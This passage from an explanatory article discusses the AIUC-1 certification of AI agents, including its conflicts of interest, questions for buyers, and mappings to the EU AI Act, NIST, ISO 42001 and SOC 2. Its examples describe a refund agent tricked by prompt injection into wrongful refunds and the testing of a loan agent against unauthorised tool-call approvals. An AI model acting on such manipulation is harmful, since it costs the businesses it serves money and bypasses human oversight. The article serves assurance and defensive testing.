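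Little public information is available on what happens if the agent fails a retest. Mindgard says that AIUC has published no remediation procedure or grace period, and advises vendors to ask their auditor about it in advance. A failure puts the certificate at risk, but no published rule covers whether AIUC would suspend it, how long the vendor has to fix the problem, or whether anyone must tell customers. The refund vendor might fail in December and fix the problem in January, with the badge on its website throughout. A retailer that relies on the certificate should therefore have a contract that requires the vendor to report failed retests.

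### Who profits when an agent passes

Zeltser considers the commercial design of AIUC-1 more important than either scoping or the choice of auditor. He cites the security researcher Zack Korman, who has argued that AIUC's combination of roles creates conflicts of interest at every step. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. AIUC writes the requirements, so it decides what an agent must do to pass.
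2. AIUC runs the technical evaluation and issues the certificate, so it also decides whether the agent has passed.
3. The vendor pays for certification and can decline to renew if it dislikes the result.
4. Certification makes it possible to sell the vendor insurance, from which AIUC earns again.
5. AIUC therefore earns more when an agent passes than when it fails, and has a reason to be lenient.

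Zeltser's precedent is the credit rating business before 2008, when companies paid the agencies that rated them, which contributed to inflated ratings.

AIUC and its partners openly describe the facts in the first four premises. The third premise is weaker here than it was for credit ratings. Labenz noted that an issuer that disliked its rating could go to another agency, but the refund vendor can only change auditors, because no one else offers an AIUC-1 certificate. That protection would shrink if rival standards appeared, as Mindgard expects. The conclusion is only about incentives, and Zeltser doesn't allege that AIUC has passed an agent it should have failed.

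AIUC disputes the last step. Kvist said in the interview that the rating agency Moody's had no financial stake in its ratings apart from its reputation, whereas insurance gives AIUC "skin in the game". If AIUC certifies bad agents, the insurers pay claims, AIUC earns less, and eventually no insurer will work with it. Reinsurance News quotes AIUC as saying that the cost and availability of cover depend directly on audit results, so a safer agent gets better terms.

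The strength of this reply depends on who loses money on claims. AIUC doesn't pay them, because it acts as a managing general agent for established insurers. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) says that traditional insurers back the ElevenLabs policy but doesn't name them. Mindgard names Beazley as one partner, citing unspecified media reports. According to Mindgard, AIUC keeps a commission on the premiums and may earn more if losses are low.

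Suppose the refund vendor pays a premium of $100,000, of which AIUC's commission is $20,000, and the agent then causes an insured loss of $5 million. The carrier loses nearly $5 million. AIUC loses at most $20,000 on that policy, even if its contract requires it to return the whole commission. It would also lose standing with the carrier, which could cost it far more, but that loss is uncertain and comes later, while AIUC receives the certification fee now.

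The reply also applies only to agents whose vendors buy insurance, which certification doesn't require. If an uninsured agent fails, AIUC loses no commission. Some harms also never lead to claims, such as when customers are wrongly refused a refund and give up.

So AIUC has a stake of its own, but it is small compared with the losses. The carrier's stake is much larger and may be the better safeguard, if the carrier examines AIUC's test results itself and refuses to insure agents that did badly. It is not publicly known whether any carrier has done this. No claim on a certified agent's policy appears to have become public either, so there is no public record yet of how AIUC or its insurers behave after a large loss.

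### What a buyer should ask for

Fin advises buyers to ask for the report and not just the badge. With the report in hand, the retailer should ask the vendor:

- Which agent, model version, tools, data flows and channels did the audit cover, and are they the ones we are buying?
- Which quarterly version of AIUC-1 did the auditor use?
- For each kind of attack, how many distinct attacks did AIUC try, how many attempts did it make, and how many succeeded in the first and last rounds?
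- When was the latest retest, what was the result, and what has changed in the product since?
- Who audited the evidence, and did that firm or AIUC also help design the safeguards?
- Will you tell us if the agent fails a retest or the certificate lapses?
- If you have insurance, who is the carrier, what are the limit and the exclusions, and can we claim on it ourselves?

The last question needs a careful reading of the policy. According to TBPN Digest, ElevenLabs' insurance covers data leakage and financial loss from hallucinations. A refund that someone obtained through prompt injection is not obviously either.

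For a high-risk use, the retailer can ask for more than the general certificate. Kvist said that AIUC was experimenting with certifying single deployments, in which it tests the agent with one customer's policies and users. He called this the highest level of assurance a company can get. AIUC would test the refund agent against the retailer's actual refund rules, with the retailer's payment system connected, before the agent handles any customer's refund request.

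## How AIUC-1 maps to the EU AI Act, NIST, ISO 42001 and SOC 2

Vendors with an AIUC-1 certificate usually have to deal with other frameworks too, and would like to reuse their evidence. To help with this, AIUC publishes crosswalks, which are tables that match AIUC-1's requirements to the clauses of another framework. Aguardic lists official crosswalks to the EU AI Act, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, ISO 42001, the Cloud Security Alliance's AI controls, and a list of common security risks from OWASP, a software security non-profit. It doesn't list one for SOC 2.

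### What a crosswalk shows

A row in a crosswalk shows that two texts address the same matter, but a company that has satisfied one may not have satisfied the other. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) hosts crosswalks that outside users submit. It warns in *Crosswalk Documents* that a listing does not imply NIST's endorsement or mean that either text fully covers the other.

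NIST hosts a crosswalk that matches its framework to the final draft of ISO 42001. The crosswalk pairs Govern 1.4, which calls for transparent policies on managing risk, with ISO's clauses on assessing and treating AI risks. The match is correct, but a company could assess and treat every risk carefully and still fall short of Govern 1.4 if it kept the policy in a folder that few of its staff open.

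Percentages can also mislead. The Art of Service, which sells crosswalks, gives two percentages for ISO 42001 and the EU AI Act. According to its *Cross-Framework Mapping*, the 100 percent in the page's header is the share of ISO controls with at least one possible match in the Act, and the other is the share of the Act's controls that the ISO evidence supports. The first figure would still be 100 percent if every ISO control matched the same five articles and most of the Act had no match. The Art of Service's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 EU AI Act* adds that the result often changes a lot when the comparison runs the other way. A buyer who hears that AIUC-1 "covers 80 percent" of a framework should ask what the vendor counted.

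### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding law. Its obligations depend on what the AI is used for, and the heaviest apply to "high-risk" systems. Breaking these can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to SafeClaw's *EU AI Act High-Risk System Requirements and Agent Gating*.

The refund agent from the previous section is probably not high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, and Annex I covers AI in products that already have EU safety rules. Refunds for lost parcels fall under neither. Article 50 still requires the vendor to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI, and requirement E016 of AIUC-1 covers the same matter. The high-risk rules would apply to an agent that assesses loan applicants.

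Those rules don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law known as the Omnibus. *EU AI Act Compliance Guide* (Spicer, 2026), written when the change was still a provisional agreement, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Modulos' *AI governance that runs on a schedule* also gives December 2027 as the date after the Omnibus, and August 2026 as the start of the Article 50 duties.

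The table matches the main technical articles for high-risk systems to the AIUC-1 requirements on the same matter.

| Article | Closest AIUC-1 requirements | What the Act adds |
|---|---|---|
| 9. Risk management | C001, C002, C005, C012 | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, throughout the system's life |
| 10. Data | A001, A003 (weak match) | Quality and representativeness of training and test data |
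| 12. Record-keeping | E015 | Automatic logging of the events needed to trace risks and monitor the system |
| 14. Human oversight | C007, C009 | Overseers who understand the system's limits and can override it |
| 15. Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | B001–B009, D001–D004 | Accuracy levels stated in the instructions for use |

Article 10 is the weakest match. It concerns whether the data used to develop the system were relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible, while Domain A mostly concerns whether the agent leaks or misuses customers' data. A loan agent whose training records included very few young applicants could meet every requirement in Domain A. The bias tests under C010 might catch the resulting unfair answers, but they wouldn't show that the provider had checked its data.

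The match on record-keeping is much closer, provided the vendor logs the right things. SafeClaw, which sells software for controlling agents, says that for an agent, Article 12 means logging individual actions, such as opening a file or running a command, and that a chat transcript wouldn't be enough.

AIUC-1 partly covers the EU AI Act's requirements for human oversight. According to Open Cybersecurity, human review under C007 has an agreed time limit, and C009 includes controls that let the user pause, stop or redirect the agent. Article 14 of the Act also requires a way to stop the system, but that does little good if, for example, a loan officer approves every recommendation. The article also requires that the people in charge can interpret the output and resist the habit of trusting it too much.

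Vendors' crosswalks need checking too. Aguardic claims "significant overlap" between AIUC-1 and Articles 9, 11, 13, 14, 15 and 52 of the EU AI Act. Transparency was in Article 52 of the Commission's original proposal, but it is in Article 50 of the final Act. The list also omits Article 12, although its match with E015 is one of the closest in the comparison.

An AIUC-1 certificate would not have legal force even if the standard matched the EU AI Act perfectly. The Act gives a "presumption of conformity" to systems that follow harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request and the Commission then lists in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities start by assuming that such a system meets the parts of the Act that the standard covers. AIUC-1 is a private company's text and has not gone through that process, so its certificate does not create this presumption.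 An ISO 42001 certificate doesn't create it either.

The provider of the loan agent can still put its AIUC-1 test results in the technical documentation that the Act requires. It then has to show that the system meets each article, complete the Act's own conformity assessment, sign a declaration of conformity and apply the CE mark.

Some duties fall on the bank that uses the agent, whatever certificates the vendor holds. AgentCertified says AIUC-1 does not cover Articles 26 and 27 of the EU AI Act. Under Article 26, the bank must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the agent and monitor how it works. Under Article 27, it must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before it starts using the agent for credit decisions. AgentCertified also says AIUC-1 lacks human oversight, but this overlooks C007 and C009.

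### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's framework is guidance that any organisation can adopt in whole or in part. EC-Council's *EU AI Act, NIST RMF and ISO/IEC 42001* describes it as voluntary, with no means of enforcement. NIST issues no certificate for it, so a vendor that advertises itself as "NIST AI RMF certified" was not certified by NIST.

The framework has four functions, and AIUC-1 has requirements that fit each of them:

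- **Govern** covers policies and responsibility, like much of Domain E.
- **Map** covers the setting in which the AI works and the harm it could do there, which overlaps with the risk taxonomy in C001.
- **Measure** covers testing and tracking those risks. B001, C010–C012, D002 and D004 provide outside tests.
- **Manage** covers deciding which risks to deal with first and responding to them, as in C007 and the failure plans in E001–E003.

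AIUC-1 is stricter on testing because it sets intervals and requires outsiders for some tests, whereas the framework leaves most such choices to the organisation. The framework is broader on the decisions around testing, such as how much risk is acceptable and whether the agent should be in use at all. For the refund agent, AIUC can supply the rate at which attacks succeed, but the retailer has to decide what to do about it. One success in 500 attempts might be tolerable if the agent has a $200 limit, but not if the limit is $20,000.

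### ISO 42001

ISO 42001 sets out how an organisation should manage AI. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, calls it the first AI management system standard that organisations can be certified against, and contrasts it with the EU AI Act, which defines what companies must achieve. Companies following the standard plan, act, check the results and make corrections in a repeating cycle.

The company also writes a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls it uses and justifies the ones it leaves out. Annex A has 38 controls to choose from, according to *EU AI Act ↔ ISO 42001 mapping*. The certifier audits in two stages and returns every year. An outside accreditation body, such as the ANSI National Accreditation Board in the United States, checks the certifier's competence, whereas AIUC accredits its own auditors.

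A company can meet ISO 42001 without anyone outside it testing a particular agent. Control A.6.2.4, on verification and validation, requires the company to define how it tests its AI systems and keep evidence that it does. The ISO auditor examines that process, usually through interviews and a sample of records. If the company tested a refund agent only with polite customers and never tried to trick it, the auditor might see complete test records and find nothing wrong.

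An AIUC-1 certificate, by contrast, can show that the refund agent withstood attack, but it doesn't cover the vendor's other agents or how the vendor's management decides to build a new one.

Sigman recommends that a company with a mature governance programme start with ISO 42001 and then add the technical safeguards for AIUC-1. A company with strong safeguards but little formal governance may do better to start with AIUC-1. Sensiba says that ISO 42001 holders have a head start, particularly on governance and data security, and that many companies can pursue both at once. Both sources come from firms that sell these audits, and those firms have little reason to recommend getting only one.

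KPMG started with ISO 42001 in November 2025 and got the AIUC-1 certificate for its agent platform in 2026. A KPMG executive told CFO Dive that not every agent needs independent certification, and that the effort should depend on the agent's purpose, authority and access. AIUC-1 is more useful to a start-up with one agent and a customer asking how it behaves under attack, while ISO 42001 is more useful to a large company whose customers ask how it governs dozens of AI systems.

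### One requirement across three frameworks

D003 requires safeguards that stop an agent from using tool calls to take unauthorised actions, access restricted information or make decisions beyond the calls' intended scope. D004 requires third-party testing for the same three failures, according to myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*.

In the loan example, the agent may read an applicant's credit file and recommend a decision, but only a loan officer may approve the loan. To meet D003, the vendor configures the lending software to reject any approval that comes from the agent's account. The vendor's evidence is the configuration and a log of a rejected attempt. For D004, it also has a quarterly report from testers who tried to get a loan approved through the agent.

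| Framework | Closest clauses | What the evidence helps to show | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Article 15, with Article 14 for the officer's role | The agent resists attempts to make it approve loans | Accuracy of the recommendations, data quality, effective oversight, the conformity assessment |
| NIST framework | Measure 2.6 (safety) and 2.7 (security and resilience) | Somebody tested and documented this risk | A stated risk tolerance, and evidence that the agent fails safely outside what it knows |
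| ISO 42001 | A.6.2.4 (verification and validation) and A.6.2.6 (operation and monitoring) | The company tested and monitored one of its systems | A process for all the AI systems in scope, plus internal audits and management review |

The EU AI Act's row has the largest gap. The lending software could block every unauthorised approval while the agent used bad data to recommend rejecting good applicants. The loan officer's decision would still be authorised, and D003 would have worked as intended.

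The choice of clauses is a judgement. The Art of Service links Article 15 to the NIST and ISO items in the table. Aguardic's list of ISO controls that overlap with AIUC-1 includes neither A.6.2.4 nor A.6.2.6, but it does include A.9.4, on the intended use of an AI system, which also fits D003 well. AIUC's official crosswalk may differ from both. A vendor should keep the underlying evidence and be ready to explain it, because an assessor may not accept the row in the table.

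### SOC 2 and the AICPA offering

SOC 2 overlaps with AIUC-1 on ordinary security. Its criteria cover who can access a system, how the company approves changes, how it responds to incidents and how it checks suppliers. A vendor can reuse much of its SOC 2 evidence for Domain E and parts of Domain B.

A retailer's SOC 2 controls can all work while its refund agent still issues a refund it shouldn't. The agent has its own account in the payment system, a manager has approved its permissions, and the system logs each refund. A customer then persuades the agent to refund a parcel that did arrive. The access control worked, because the agent was allowed to issue refunds, and the log is accurate. The accountant could find no exception, even though the retailer would lose $200. SOC 2's optional processing integrity category covers whether a system processes transactions correctly, but even that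 doesn't require anyone to test the agent with persuasive lies.

In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC launched a joint offering to fill this gap. Bramwell reports that the two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as combining SOC 2 and AIUC-1 for AI agents. A buyer would get evidence on the vendor's controls and the agent's behaviour together.

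Only a licensed, independent CPA can issue a SOC 2 report, and only a firm accredited by AIUC can perform an AIUC-1 audit. If those rules carry over to a combined audit, a single firm would need to be a CPA firm with AIUC accreditation to handle both halves. Sensiba, for example, has a SOC 2 practice and moved from provisional to full AIUC-1 accreditation in November 2026.

A buyer should check who reached the conclusion on each part. An accountant's opinion on the vendor's access controls doesn't cover how many attacks the agent withstood. The AICPA's involvement gives AIUC-1 the support of an established professional body, which it lacked at launch. But it doesn't remove AIUC's financial interest in the result if AIUC still runs the tests.

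The AICPA is also revising SOC 2. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, reports on a public consultation about the criteria that CPAs use to assess controls. The consultation runs until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). In November the AICPA proposed changes to separate criteria for how a report describes the vendor's system (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, 2026).

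KPMG expects the revised criteria to cover emerging technologies such as AI, which could bring SOC 2 closer to AIUC-1. The retailer might learn from a better system description that an agent issues the refunds, which model it runs on and which tools it can use. The accountant might also examine controls written for agents. But the accountant would still be examining only the vendor's controls, so the retailer would need AIUC-1 or something like it for the results of an attack. Until the AICPA adopts final criteria, vendors shouldn't count on the new text to answer questions about AI. Any mapping between SOC 2 and AIUC-1 may need redoing after the criteria are adopted.

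### The STAR registry

The Cloud Security Alliance runs STAR (Security, Trust, Assurance and Risk), a public registry in which cloud and AI providers document their security and privacy controls. The registry already accepted ISO 42001 certificates. On 30 June 2026, the Alliance announced that companies with both a STAR listing and an AIUC-1 certificate could add an "AIUC-1 AI Agent Trustmark" to the listing by contacting the Alliance.

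This makes certified vendors easier to find and lets buyers see the mark beside a vendor's other credentials. The mark is based on AIUC's certification, without a second test of the agent, and the Alliance is one of the technical contributors to AIUC-1. Because the listing is for a company and the certificate covers a particular agent, a retailer that finds the refund vendor in STAR still has to check the certificate's scope.
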